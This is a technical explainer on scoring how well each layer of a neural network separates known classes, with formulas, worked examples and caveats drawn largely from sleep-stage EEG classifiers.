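# Measuring how well each layer of a neural network separates known classes

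## What it means for a layer to separate classes

A deep neural network processes its input in layers. The input layer takes in raw data, such as the pixels of an image. Each later layer computes new numbers from those of the previous layer, and the output layer produces the result, which in a classifier is a predicted category for the input. The layers in between are called hidden layers, and the numbers a hidden layer produces for a single input are its hidden activations. The categories are usually thoroughly mixed in the raw data, and a classifier has to separate them by the time it reaches the output. Layer-wise separation scores measure how much of this separation each layer has achieved.

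Sleep stages are an example of known classes. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the sleeper's scalp. A specialist scores the night's recording in 30-second pieces, called epochs (unrelated to training epochs), and assigns each to one of five stages: wakefulness, rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, or one of three grades of non-REM sleep, from the light N1 to the deep N3. Krauss, Metzner and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and visualization of sleep stages based on deep neural networks*, trained a network to assign these stages from a single EEG channel, using full-night recordings from 68 people and a specialist's scoring as the target.

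An epoch's class label is the sleep stage the specialist assigned to it, and all epochs with the same label form a class. Specialists don't always agree on these labels. *Capturing the Development of Internal Representations in a High-Performing Deep Network* (Paisarnsrisomsuk, Ruiz and Alvarez, 2021), which presents a second sleep-stage network, cites a mean agreement of 82.6% between human scorers and notes that they are least reliable on light sleep. We should therefore expect some overlap between N1 and the other stages in any layer, and this overlap may be partly due to the labels.

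Suppose a layer has only two units. Each epoch then yields two numbers, which can be plotted as a point with one unit's output along each axis. Real layers need more axes, but the same geometry applies, and the distance between two points is still the square root of the sum of the squared differences along each axis. In the sleep-stage network of *SERF* (2022), the recurrent layer turns each epoch into a point with 512 coordinates. The first layer of the network that Paisarnsrisomsuk and colleagues built outputs 16 numbers at each of 15,000 moments, so a single input becomes a point with 240,000 coordinates; the output layer of the same network has five. Their paper uses "activation vector" to mean the responses of one unit to all the inputs, whereas a point here consists of the responses of all the layer's units to one input.

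### Kinds of layer

A convolutional layer slides short filters along the signal and records how strongly each stretch matches each filter. A sleep spindle, a burst of fast waves lasting half a second to two seconds, can therefore produce the same response anywhere in the epoch. The filters in the first layer of SERF span about one second of EEG. Pooling layers, usually placed between convolutional layers, shorten the output, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each stretch.

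A recurrent layer processes a sequence step by step, carrying a memory from each step to the next. The usual type in sleep research is the long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, in which adjustable gates control what the memory keeps and drops. *DeepSleepNet* (2017) describes memory cells that tracked wakefulness or sleep onset, with values that turned positive when the sleeper was in that stage. Because of this memory, the activations for one epoch of sleep can depend on the epochs around it.

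In a dense layer, each unit computes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. Classifiers commonly end in a dense layer with a softmax, a function that turns these sums into probabilities that add up to one.

A module is a group of layers of one kind within a larger network. Krauss and colleagues' network has three modules: a convolutional module of eleven layers with nine pooling layers among them, a recurrent module of two LSTM layers, and a single dense layer with five outputs.

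Two further designs complicate the idea of a layer's position. A residual network adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, so information can also bypass the block. In *How deep is deep enough?*, Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019) scored the layers of ResNet50, a residual network for images. They had to follow many parallel paths and concentrated on the points where the paths rejoin. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, splits its input into small pieces (tokens) and keeps a separate list of numbers for each. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with dense layers, which process each token separately. Both kinds of layer add their results to their input.

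### Clustering scores with the labels given

The silhouette score is the best known of these scores and is older than any of these networks. *Silhouettes* (Rousseeuw, 1987) introduced it to help people judge whether the groups found by a clustering algorithm, which divides unlabelled objects into groups by their distances, are real. This needs checking because an algorithm told to find three groups will return three groups from any data. The score compares an object's mean distance to its own group with its mean distance to the nearest other group, on a scale from -1 to 1. In one of the paper's examples, a class of Belgian political science students rated the dissimilarity between twelve countries from 1 to 9. When asked for two groups, the algorithm put India with the Communist states, but India's score was -0.04, which means it lay between the groups. The average score over all twelve countries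 was 0.28 with two groups and 0.33 with three, which favors three groups.

Rousseeuw kept the distances between the countries fixed and varied the grouping. But the silhouette can be calculated from any grouping and set of distances, so the grouping can also come from a sleep specialist's labels. In layer analysis, these labels stay fixed while the distances change, because each layer gives the same epochs new coordinates. Any increase in the score is therefore due to the layer. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), on the failure of safety classifiers, defines the silhouette this way, with "class" in place of Rousseeuw's "cluster".

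*A Distance-based Separability Measure for Internal Cluster Validation* (2021) distinguishes internal validation, which uses only the data to judge the groups an algorithm found, from external validation, which compares those groups with the true labels. A layer score does not quite fit either category, because it applies a formula from internal validation to the true labels instead of to groups an algorithm found. In clustering, Rousseeuw suggests that one might move an object with a negative score into the neighbouring group. With a layer score, the labels are fixed, so an epoch that the specialist scored as N2 stays N2, and a negative score means that the layer has placed it nearer, on average, to the epochs of another stage than to the other N2 epochs.

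Silhouettes still favour groups of a certain shape when applied to known classes. Rousseeuw recommends them for compact, clearly separated groups, and the averaging behind them works best when the groups are roughly spherical. Classes defined by people may not have that shape. For example, Paisarnsrisomsuk and colleagues found that wakefulness before and after sleep was much easier to recognise than wakefulness in the middle of the night, and concluded that the two differ. A layer might well represent them as two tight groups far apart. The "wake" class would then score badly because it is spread out, even if no other stage came near it.

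Scoring a trained classifier's layers can also be circular. Whereas a clustering algorithm fits the grouping to the points, training fits the points to the grouping by adjusting the weights until inputs with different labels produce different outputs. A large network can do this partly by memorising its examples, and a score computed on those examples will overstate how well it separates new inputs. The score should therefore be computed on held-out data, meaning inputs that played no part in training. When Schilling and colleagues trained networks of 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the training images separated better than the test images in every layer. Krauss and colleagues held out 14 of their 68 recordings, one per person, so their test epochs come from sleepers whose recordings were not used in training. Their pictures of the layers,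 though, come from a training recording.

A depth profile plots the score at every layer against the layer's position, from input to output. *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) used 512 answers by the language model Qwen3-8B to each problem in the Game of 24, a puzzle about reaching 24 by arithmetic. It sorted the answers by kind of solution and calculated the silhouette in every layer. The 32nd layer had a high silhouette and large distances between the kinds of solution, and the rest of the study used that layer.

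### Why a number and not a picture

The obvious alternative is to plot each layer's points in two dimensions, colour them by class and inspect the result. The two most common methods in this literature are multidimensional scaling (MDS) and t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE). MDS preserves the distances between all pairs of points as closely as possible, while t-SNE mainly keeps close neighbours close. t-SNE also has a setting, the perplexity, that amounts to a guess at how many close neighbours each point has.

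t-SNE is a poor instrument for judging separation because it distorts the very things in question. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, gave it two clusters, one ten times as dispersed as the other, and the plots showed them at about the same size. Three clusters at unequal distances came out equally spaced at some perplexities. Even 500 points of pure random noise fell into convincing clumps when the perplexity was 2.

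Careful tuning cannot fix this, as *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves. The proof uses the fact that adding the same constant to every squared distance in the data doesn't change the set of plots t-SNE can produce. Take two classes in which members of the same class lie 1 apart and members of different classes lie 3 apart. The silhouette is (3 − 1)/3, or about 0.67. If we add 100 to each squared distance, the distances become roughly 10.05 and 10.44 and the silhouette drops to about 0.04, but t-SNE can still produce the same plot. In general, one perfectly clustered plot can come from data with any silhouette between 0 and 1, so two layers of a network could yield identical plots even if one has a silhouette near 0 and the other near 1.

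Repeating the plot does not help much either. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) ran UMAP, a relative of t-SNE, on 31 data sets, up to 1,000 times each. On one data set, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. On another, a featureless cloud of random points, the runs agreed almost perfectly and all showed the same spurious dense patches. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts commonly misread projections by interpreting distances between clusters when the projection does not preserve those distances.

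MDS is more stable than t-SNE, which Krauss and colleagues called highly unstable before choosing MDS for their sleep data. But MDS still reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, and it may lose different amounts of information in different layers. Schilling and colleagues consider it impossible to compare the degree of separation in two such projections when the layers have different numbers of units, as they do in most networks.

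Separation can also be judged by eye, but plots can mislead. Paisarnsrisomsuk and colleagues concluded from a t-SNE plot that one filter in the ninth layer of their network specialized in wakefulness. But when they measured the association between the filter's responses and each sleep stage, wakefulness scored only 0.25, barely above N2 at 0.21. They rechecked the plot and found that their software had drawn the wake epochs last, on top of the others. Plots are still useful because they can show which classes overlap, which a single average conceals. In the same study, the plots and the numbers agreed most of the time.

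Output accuracy is a more familiar measure, but it describes the network as a whole. Knowing that a network classifies 84.5% of epochs correctly does not reveal whether the stages separated gradually or suddenly near the end, whereas a depth profile allowed Krauss and colleagues to report a clear gain at the recurrent layers. Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen also point out in *ChannelExplorer* that a model can predict correctly while its activations for one class overlap with those for another. One can measure accuracy at a hidden layer by attaching a new classifier to it. Schilling and colleagues object that this distorts the network, which seems too strong, since the original layers can stay frozen while the new classifier trains. But they are right that the resulting accuracy is no longer a property of those layers alone.

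### Compact, decodable, used

A good score in a layer directly implies only that the classes form tight groups there, not that the layer contains the information needed to tell them apart or that the network relies on that information.

A layer can hold enough information to tell classes apart without grouping each class tightly. Imagine two classes as parallel lines of points, each 100 units long and one unit apart. A straight cut through the gap sorts every point correctly. Yet a typical point is about as far from the members of its own class as from those of the other, so the silhouette is close to zero. Such classes are decodable, meaning that some classifier can recover them from the activations, but they are not compact. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compared the two approaches on image networks and observed that a linear classifier,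 because it has labels to train on, can divide data that are spread evenly and form no clusters. If classes are tight and far apart, it is fairly safe to infer that they are easy to decode.

Whether the network uses the difference between two classes is a causal question, because it depends on whether removing that difference would change the output. In a plain chain of layers, if the output tells two classes apart, they must be decodable in every earlier layer, because the remaining layers act as a classifier that recovers them. (This need not hold with a recurrent module, which can also draw on neighbouring epochs.) However, a layer may also keep classes apart along directions that the later layers ignore. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) points out that classifiers attached to hidden layers receive training that the network's own last layer never had, so when they are trained on the true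 labels, they measure a layer's potential. It proposes training them on the network's predictions instead, which brings the measurement closer to what the network does but still involves no intervention.

The sleep networks show how hard it is to determine which inputs a separation depends on. In a plot of their first layer, Paisarnsrisomsuk and colleagues saw that wakefulness and REM were already separate from N2 and N3. They suspected that eye movements were the reason, since the eyes move in both wakefulness and REM and one of the three input channels recorded them. So they trained new networks without that channel. The same division appeared in the first layer when the network had two EEG channels, but only REM stood out when it had one. They concluded that the separation depends mainly on the EEG. However, the experiment shows only that the EEG is enough for a network that has no other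 input. The original network may still have relied on the eye channel. Testing this would require disturbing that channel, or the activations that carry its signal, in the original network and observing the output.

Researchers can steer a language model's answers by adding a chosen vector to its activations in one layer, but the layer that best separates the classes is not always the best one to steer. In the experiments of *TopoSteer* (2026), a topological score of how the activations connect often ranked the candidate layers better than class separability did.

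## How the scores are calculated

All separation scores use a table of one layer's hidden activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and the class label of every row. In the formulas below, $N$ is the number of inputs, $D$ the number of units and $K$ the number of classes. Row $i$ of the table is the point $x_i$, class $c$ contains $n_c$ points, and $d(x_i,x_j)$ is the straight-line distance between two points.

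For example, suppose a layer has a single unit that outputs 0, 1 and 2 for the three inputs in class A and 5, 6 and 7 for the three in class B. Most people would call these classes well separated, because the gap between them is 3, while each class spans only 2.

### The silhouette score

The silhouette score compares two averages for each point. The first, $a(i)$, is the mean distance from point $i$ to the other members of its own class $c$:

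$$a(i)=\frac{1}{n_c-1}\sum_{j\in c,\;j\neq i} d(x_i,x_j)$$

For the second, one calculates the mean distance from the point to each of the other classes in turn and keeps the smallest:

$$b(i)=\min_{c'\neq c}\;\frac{1}{n_{c'}}\sum_{j\in c'} d(x_i,x_j)$$

Rousseeuw calls the class with this smallest distance the point's neighbour. The silhouette of the point is then

$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$$

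Dividing by the larger average keeps the result between -1 and 1, and higher is better.

In the example, the point at 0 is 1 and 2 away from the other members of class A, so $a = 1.5$. It is 5, 6 and 7 away from the members of class B, so $b = 6$. Its silhouette is $(6-1.5)/6 = 0.75$. The same steps give $(5-1)/5 = 0.8$ for the point at 1 and $(4-1.5)/4 = 0.625$ for the point at 2. Class B mirrors class A, so the mean over all six points is the mean of these three values, 0.725. The points at 0 and 2 have the same $a$, but the point at 2 scores lower because it is closer to class B.

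The silhouette is a ratio of distances, so multiplying all the activations by ten doesn't change it. If a class has only one member, $a(i)$ is undefined for that point, and Rousseeuw sets its score to 0, a choice he admits is arbitrary. According to *An upper bound of the silhouette validation metric for clustering* (2025), averages near 1 indicate compact, well-separated groups, and averages near 0 indicate overlapping groups. But an average near 0 can also come from a layer where half the points score well and the other half score badly.

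Most people calculate these scores with scikit-learn, a Python library. Its silhouette function, described in the manual page *Clustering*, takes the activations and a list of labels.

The function needs one definite label per point, which is awkward when specialists disagree. Vardakas, Papakostas and Likas (2024), in *Deep Clustering Using the Soft Silhouette Score*, describe a version that uses label probabilities instead. For each class, it weights distances to other points by the probability that those points belong to the class. It then calculates the point's silhouette under each possible label and averages these silhouettes, weighted by the point's own label probabilities. They developed it to train networks on unlabelled data. For sleep recordings, the share of specialists who chose each stage could serve as the probability.

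### The generalized discrimination value

Schilling and colleagues designed the GDV specifically to compare layers. The calculation has four steps, and the first puts all units on the same scale:

$$s_{i,k}=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{x_{i,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $x_{i,k}$ is the output of unit $k$ for input $i$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that unit's output over all $N$ inputs, regardless of class. The standard deviation divides by $N$, not $N-1$. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, called z-scoring, stops a unit from dominating the distances just because its outputs are large. A unit that gives the same output for every input has a standard deviation of 0, so one has to drop it before z-scoring.

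The second step is the mean distance between members of the same class, and the third is the mean distance between members of two different classes:

$$\bar d(c)=\frac{2}{n_c(n_c-1)}\sum_{i<j;\;i,j\in c} d(s_i,s_j)$$

$$\bar d(c,c')=\frac{1}{n_c\,n_{c'}}\sum_{i\in c}\sum_{j\in c'} d(s_i,s_j)$$

The last step averages the within-class distances over the classes, subtracts the average of the between-class distances over all pairs of classes, and divides by the square root of the number of units, which is meant to make layers of different widths comparable:

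$$\mathrm{GDV}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c}\bar d(c)-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{c<c'}\bar d(c,c')\right]$$

A more negative GDV means better separation. In the six-point example, the overall mean is 3.5 and the squared deviations from it add up to 41.5, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{41.5/6}$, or 2.63. The first step also multiplies by 1/2, so it divides every distance by 5.26. The distances within each class are 1, 1 and 2, which average 1.33, or 0.25 after scaling. The nine distances between the classes average 5, or 0.95 after scaling. There is only one unit, so the GDV is 0.25 - 0.95, or -0.70.

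The factor 1/2 sets one end of the scale at -1, the GDV of two equal-sized classes that have each collapsed to a single point. After z-scoring and halving, each unit's value is -1/2 for one class and +1/2 for the other. The two points are then 1 apart along each of the $D$ axes, so the distance between them is $\sqrt{D}$ and the GDV is -1. Without the factor, the GDV would be -2.

Schilling and colleagues describe the -1 end of the scale differently, as do Metzner, Schilling and colleagues (2022) in *Classification at the accuracy limit*. Both papers state that two Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters reach -1 when the mean distance between them is twice the clusters' standard deviation. This is true only if the standard deviation is calculated over all the points together. If each class's own standard deviation is used instead, two Gaussian classes on a single unit with centres two standard deviations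 apart still overlap noticeably and have a GDV of about -0.34.

Schilling and colleagues tested the score on two artificial Gaussian clusters in two dimensions, centred at (0,0) and (1,1). With a standard deviation of 0.2 along each axis, the clusters were clearly apart and the GDV was -0.72. With a standard deviation of 1, they overlapped heavily and the GDV was -0.14. The scale is strict. In the first case the centres were about seven standard deviations apart, and the score was still well short of -1. Across 10,000 random data sets with two to ten classes, most values fell between -0.4 and 0, with an average of -0.115. Metzner and colleagues later varied the separation between two ten-dimensional Gaussian classes in small steps, using 100 data sets for each setting, and the average GDV improved steadily as the classes moved apart.

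Shuffling the labels gives a GDV of 0 on average. In large samples the score cannot rise above 0, because the mean distance between two populations is never smaller than the average of the mean distances within them. Small samples can give slightly positive values, which should be interpreted the same way as 0.

The GDV depends somewhat on the number of classes, although Schilling and colleagues claim that it does not and that one can therefore compare networks trained on different tasks. Standardising fixes the total spread of the points, so the largest possible average distance between classes shrinks as the number of classes grows. For $K$ classes of equal size, the lowest possible GDV is $-\sqrt{K/(2(K-1))}$, which is -1 for two classes, -0.87 for three, -0.79 for the five sleep stages and -0.75 for ten image categories. A GDV of -0.6 is therefore a better result with five classes than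 with two. The limit is the same for every layer of a network, so it does not distort a depth profile.

Because the first step rescales each unit separately, the GDV also depends on how the layer divides its information among the units. When Schilling and colleagues multiplied their random data sets by random matrices, replacing each unit with a mixture of all the units, the GDV rose or fell by as much as 0.1. Some of that change comes from stretching the data, but a pure rotation can also change the GDV, even though it preserves every distance and therefore every silhouette calculated on the raw activations.

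### Scores based on class centres

The next three scores replace most of the distances between points with distances to class centres. The centre of a class, $m_c$, is the mean of its points.

The Davies–Bouldin index first measures the spread of each class as the mean distance from its points to its centre, $S_c$. (scikit-learn's manual calls this the cluster diameter, though it is really an average radius.) For each pair of classes it then divides the sum of the two spreads by the distance between the two centres. Each class keeps its largest ratio, which belongs to the class it is most easily confused with, and the index is the mean of these:

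$$\mathrm{DB}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c}\;\max_{c'\neq c}\;\frac{S_c+S_{c'}}{d(m_c,m_{c'})}$$

Lower values of the index are better, and 0 is the best. In the example, the centres are at 1 and 6. The distances from the points of class A to their centre are 1, 0 and 1, so the spread is 2/3. Class B has the same spread. The index is $(2/3+2/3)/5$, or 0.27.

The trace ratio uses squared distances. It divides the spread of the class centres around the overall mean $m$ by the spread of the points around their own class centres:

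$$\frac{B}{W}=\frac{\sum_c n_c\,\lVert m_c-m\rVert^2}{\sum_c\sum_{i\in c}\lVert x_i-m_c\rVert^2}$$

The name comes from writing $B$ and $W$ as matrices, which also record how the units vary together. The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal, so it adds up the variances of the individual units and leaves out their correlations. In the example, both centres are 2.5 from the overall mean of 3.5, so $B = 6 \times 2.5^2 = 37.5$. The squared distances within the classes add up to 4, so the ratio is about 9.4. Equivalently, about 90% of the total variance (37.5 of 41.5) lies between the classes.

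In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate the trace ratio in the 24 main layers of TabPFN-3, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. They call it the Fisher discriminant ratio. Other authors use that name for a score that, unlike the trace ratio, takes the correlations into account, so numbers from different papers are comparable only if they use the same formula.

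The Calinski–Harabasz index is the trace ratio with a correction for the number of points and classes:

$$\mathrm{CH}=\frac{B}{W}\cdot\frac{N-K}{K-1}$$

In the example, the correction is 4/1, which gives 37.5 (equal to $B$ only by coincidence). With shuffled labels, the index is about 1 regardless of the number of points, whereas the trace ratio is about $(K-1)/(N-K)$. If every layer processes the same inputs, the correction is the same for every layer, so the two depth profiles have exactly the same shape and should not be presented as independent evidence.

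Squaring makes $B$ and $W$ sensitive to outliers. If we move the last point of class B from 7 to 17, the trace ratio falls by almost 90%, from 9.4 to 1.1, while the mean silhouette falls by about half, from 0.725 to 0.37. All three scores also reduce each class to its centre and its spread. If one class forms a ring around another, their centres coincide and the trace ratio is 0, even if every point of one class is far from every point of the other.

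Comparisons between these scores come from clustering. A 2025 study, *The Silhouette coefficient and the Davies-Bouldin index are more informative than Dunn*, ran a clustering algorithm on data that gradually became easier or harder to divide into two groups, and checked whether six scores changed accordingly. The silhouette and the Davies–Bouldin index were the most reliable, ahead of Calinski–Harabasz. The test covered only two convex groups (groups without dents or holes), so it offers limited guidance for a layer with ten classes of unknown shape. *An easy guide to the Davies-Bouldin index for unsupervised internal clustering evaluation* (Chicco, 2026) found that the Davies–Bouldin index works poorly with unequal group sizes, groups that are not compact, and data with many dimensions. The last two problems should also affect hidden layers. Unequal sizes may matter less there, because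 the labels are fixed and the sizes cannot change the groups.

### The nearest-neighbour separation index

All the scores so far average over whole classes. The separation index uses only the closest point. Saffar, Kalhor and Habibnia (2024), in *A geometric approach for accelerating neural networks designed for classification problems*, calculate it by finding the nearest other point to each point and counting how often the two have the same label:

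$$\mathrm{SI}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\delta\bigl(y_i,\,y_{nn(i)}\bigr)$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of point $i$, $nn(i)$ is its nearest neighbour, and $\delta$ is 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't. The index runs from 0 to 1, and higher values mean better separation. It equals the accuracy of a classifier that gives each point the label of its nearest neighbour, so it measures how decodable the classes are more than how compact they are.

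The index measures only how much the classes mix at their borders. If class B in the six-point example moved left to 3.1, 4.1 and 5.1, the mean silhouette would drop from 0.725 to 0.53, but the index would stay at 1 because every point's nearest neighbour would still belong to its own class. It is therefore of little use in late layers where the classes no longer mix, but it works on the ring, where the trace ratio fails.

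The chance level of this index, meaning its value with shuffled labels, is roughly the sum of the squared class shares, which is 0.2 for five equal classes and more for unequal ones. In sleep recordings, the nearest neighbour of an epoch may well be the epoch just before it, which comes from the same sleeper and is usually in the same stage. To test whether the layer groups stages across people, one should look for the nearest neighbour only among other people's epochs.

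Saffar and colleagues also define a centre-based version, which counts the points closer to the centre of their own class than to any other centre. They report that it tracks classification accuracy more closely. However, each point helps determine the centre of its own class, so the result is slightly too high when a class has few members.

### One confused pair among many classes

With two classes, the silhouette and the GDV usually agree on whether a layer separates them. With more classes, they can differ widely, because the silhouette depends only on the nearest other class, while the GDV averages over all pairs of classes.

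If members of the same class are 1 apart and members of different classes are 5 apart, every point has a silhouette of (5 - 1)/5, or 0.8. The GDV is built from the mean within-class distance minus the mean between-class distance, which for five such classes is 1 - 5 = -4. If two of the classes, say N1 and REM sleep, then mix completely, so that their members are also only 1 apart, all the points in these two classes drop to a silhouette of 0. With equally large classes, the mean silhouette falls from 0.8 to 0.48. But nine of the ten pairs of classes are as far apart as before, so the difference shrinks by only a tenth, from -4 to -3.6. The standardisation in the GDV's first step makes this change even smaller, because it spreads the remaining points out again. In a depth profile, such a change could easily be mistaken for noise, even though the layer does not separate two of the five stages.

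In the Davies–Bouldin index, by contrast, the two mixed classes outweigh the three that remain well separated, because the centres of the mixed classes almost coincide and the ratio for that pair becomes very large. A reader can tell from such a value that some classes are poorly separated, but very little about how well the layer separates the others.

A table of mean distances shows which classes are mixed, which none of these summaries does. Its diagonal holds the within-class distances and the other cells hold the between-class distances. Steps two and three of the GDV already produce these numbers. For the silhouette, one can report each class's mean and the class that is most often the neighbour of its points. Rousseeuw's original plots listed the neighbour of every object. When he divided his twelve countries into three groups, all five members of the Western group (four Western countries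 and Egypt) had the group of developing countries as their neighbour. The group averages were 0.34, 0.24 and 0.38, so the overall average of 0.33 did not show that one group was clearly weaker than the other two.

### Classes of different sizes

Sleep stages are far from equally common. N2 usually takes up about half the night, and N1 only a small part of it. The silhouettes of the individual epochs can then be combined in two ways, and the choice affects the result:

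$$S_{\text{points}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}s(i)\qquad\qquad S_{\text{classes}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in c}s(i)$$

The micro-average gives every point the same weight. The macro-average takes the mean score for each class, then averages those means with equal weight. The two averages are equal when all classes have the same number of points.

Pavlopoulos, Vardakas and Likas (2024), in *Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation*, show how much the average over points and the average over classes can differ. They generated four Gaussian clusters of 100 points each, two of which overlapped, and both averages were 0.623. Then they added 5,000 points to a cluster well away from the others. The average over points rose by 41%, although the two overlapping clusters overlapped as much as before. The average over classes hardly changed. When they added the points to a cluster close to its neighbours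 instead, the average over points fell. A network that separates N2 well and N1 badly could thus get a misleadingly high average over points because people spend more time in N2.

Rousseeuw warned against taking a high overall average silhouette at face value, using an example with eight objects. Seven are identical and form one group, and the eighth is very far away in a group of its own. The seven each have a silhouette of 1 and the eighth has 0 by convention, so the average over objects is 0.88. The average over groups would be 0.5.

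*Composite Silhouette* (2026) points out, however, that weighting all classes equally can put too much emphasis on small groups. If a test set contains only twenty N1 epochs, those twenty determine a fifth of the result, and a few doubtful labels among them can change the whole score. This is the best reason to publish each class's value and number of points, which let readers calculate either average themselves.

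scikit-learn averages the silhouette over points, while Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that ClusterCrit, a package for the statistical language R, averages it over classes. Two papers that both report "the silhouette" may therefore have calculated different quantities.

Sampling raises the same problem. The silhouette needs the distance between every pair of points, and 15,000 epochs form about 112 million pairs, so analysts often use a random sample. In the unequal data set above, a random sample of 100 points would contain, on average, fewer than two points from each small cluster. Pavlopoulos and colleagues recommend drawing the same number of points from each class instead. In their experiments, this kept the average over classes steady as the imbalance grew, while ordinary random samples of the same size made it fluctuate more.

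Unequal class sizes also affect the other scores, sometimes in opposite directions. Suppose each point of class B in the six-point example appears nine times instead of once, so that B has 27 points and A still has three, all in their original positions. The trace ratio falls from 9.4 to 3.4 because the overall mean now lies close to the centre of B. The Calinski–Harabasz index rises from 37.5 to 94.5 because there are more points. The Davies–Bouldin index stays at 0.27 because it gives both classes equal weight and the repeats change neither centre nor spread. The GDV goes from -0.70 to -1.13, which looks like a large improvement and lies beyond the supposed end of the scale.

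The result for the GDV is surprising, because its last step gives all classes equal weight, and Schilling and colleagues list independence from class size among its advantages. The first step, z-scoring, causes the problem because it calculates the standard deviation over all points together. When most points belong to one class, the standard deviation shrinks, and dividing by it increases the distances. The GDV is therefore independent of class size if all classes grow in proportion, but not if one outgrows the others. Drawing the same number of points from each class before z-scoring removes the problem and also makes the two silhouette averages identical.

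### The scores side by side

Cost in the table means how the computing time grows with the number of inputs $N$ for a layer of a given width.

| Score | Range | Better | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | -1 to 1 | Higher | $N^2$ | Classes are compact and roughly round |
| GDV | About 0 down to -1 for two equal classes, -0.79 for five | More negative | $N^2$ | All units and all pairs of classes matter equally; classes are similar in size |
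| Davies–Bouldin | 0 upwards, no limit | Lower | $N$ | A centre and an average radius describe each class |
| Calinski–Harabasz | 0 upwards, no limit | Higher | $N$ | Classes are round and similar in spread, with few outliers |
| Trace ratio | 0 upwards, no limit | Higher | $N$ | Same as Calinski–Harabasz |
| Separation index | 0 to 1 | Higher | $N^2$ | The nearest point is an independent example, not a near-copy |

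## Recording activations from convolutional, recurrent and dense layers

Every separation score starts from a table with one row per input, but many layers don't output a single row. For one epoch of a sleep recording, a convolutional layer outputs a grid of numbers, with one value per filter at each position, and a recurrent layer may output a series of vectors. The analyst has to reduce each output to one vector, and the method used can determine whether the classes look separate.

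The procedure has five steps. One puts the trained network into evaluation mode, chooses held-out inputs, picks the points at which to record, reduces each recorded output to one vector per input, and calculates the score at each point. In outline:

```
put the network into evaluation mode; switch off weight updates
chosen = equal numbers of held-out inputs from each class

for each held-out recording:
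    reset the recurrent state
    for each input x in the recording, in order:
        run the network on x
        if x is in chosen:
            for each recording point p:
                add reduce(output at p) to table[p] as a new row

for each recording point p:
    drop constant units from table[p]; standardise the others
    score[p] = silhouette(table[p], labels of chosen)
```

The same code can run with shuffled labels, or on an untrained copy of the network, to produce baselines.

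Even with frozen weights, an input's activations can vary between runs if the network is in training mode. Dropout randomly switches off some units, so the same input gives different activations each time. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's output using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, so an input's activations depend on the other inputs in that batch. Evaluation mode turns dropout off and makes batch normalisation use averages stored during training. PyTorch's *LSTM* manual page also lists a setting for dropout between stacked layers, which is easy to overlook.

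The raw input should be the first recording point, because the classes may already differ there. After that, one point per block of layers is usually enough. Krauss and colleagues, for example, recorded the input, six pooling layers, the second LSTM layer and the softmax output. It is also worth checking whether other inputs enter the network at later layers. The sleep network in *Recurrent Deep Neural Networks for Real-Time Sleep Stage Classification* adds the sleeper's age and gender to the convolutional output just before the LSTM layers, so a score taken after that point also reflects those two inputs.

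### Held-out inputs, split by person

Classes can look better separated in a layer's activations when the inputs come from the training data. In *Automatic Detection of Microsleep Episodes With Deep Learning*, Malafeev, Hertig-Godeschalk and colleagues (2021) trained networks to detect microsleeps, lapses into sleep of 1 to 15 seconds, in EEG and eye-movement recordings from patients with daytime sleepiness. Experts had marked four classes: wakefulness, microsleeps, "candidates" that met only some of the criteria for a microsleep, and a still vaguer class of drowsiness. For their best design, the researchers took 64 numbers per input from the last convolutional layer and plotted them with t-SNE. In a patient from the training set, the four classes formed clearly separate clusters with very few stray points. In a patient from the validation set, wakefulness and microsleeps formed two large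 clusters that ran into each other, and the other two classes lay mostly along the border, mixed with both. Plots for the other validation patients were generally similar.

The training plot cleanly separates the two vague classes, candidates and drowsiness, most likely because the network has memorised the examples. Two experts who scored the same five recordings barely agreed on these classes. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.09 for candidates and 0.06 for drowsiness. On the validation patients, the network's kappa was 0.04 for candidates and 0.06 for drowsiness. Both plots use t-SNE and share its weaknesses, but the kappas support the one that shows less separation.

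Holding out inputs at random is not enough if the inputs overlap or come from the same people. Malafeev and colleagues classified every sample of the signal, 200 per second, using a 16-second window around it, so each window shares 3,199 of its 3,200 time points with the next. They split the data by patient, with 53 patients for training, 12 for validation and 11 for testing. If they had split the windows at random, almost every validation window would have had a near-copy in the training set.

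The same problem can arise without overlapping windows, because a classifier can learn differences between people. In *Probing Whisper for Dysarthric Speech in Detection and Assessment*, Yue, Kayande and colleagues (2025) examined the layers of Whisper, a speech recognition model, for signs of dysarthria, a speech disorder with neurological causes. Their data came from 15 speakers, eight of them with dysarthria. They trained a linear classifier on each layer and tested it by dividing the utterances into five parts, each with the same mix of classes. Each part contains mild, moderate and severe cases, so keeping every speaker within a single part would require at least 15 speakers with dysarthria. With only eight, some of the test voices must also have been in the training data, and the best accuracy, 94.4%, may partly reflect recognition of individual speakers. The silhouette, which peaked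 around layer 13 of 24, is unaffected by this split because it needs no classifier.

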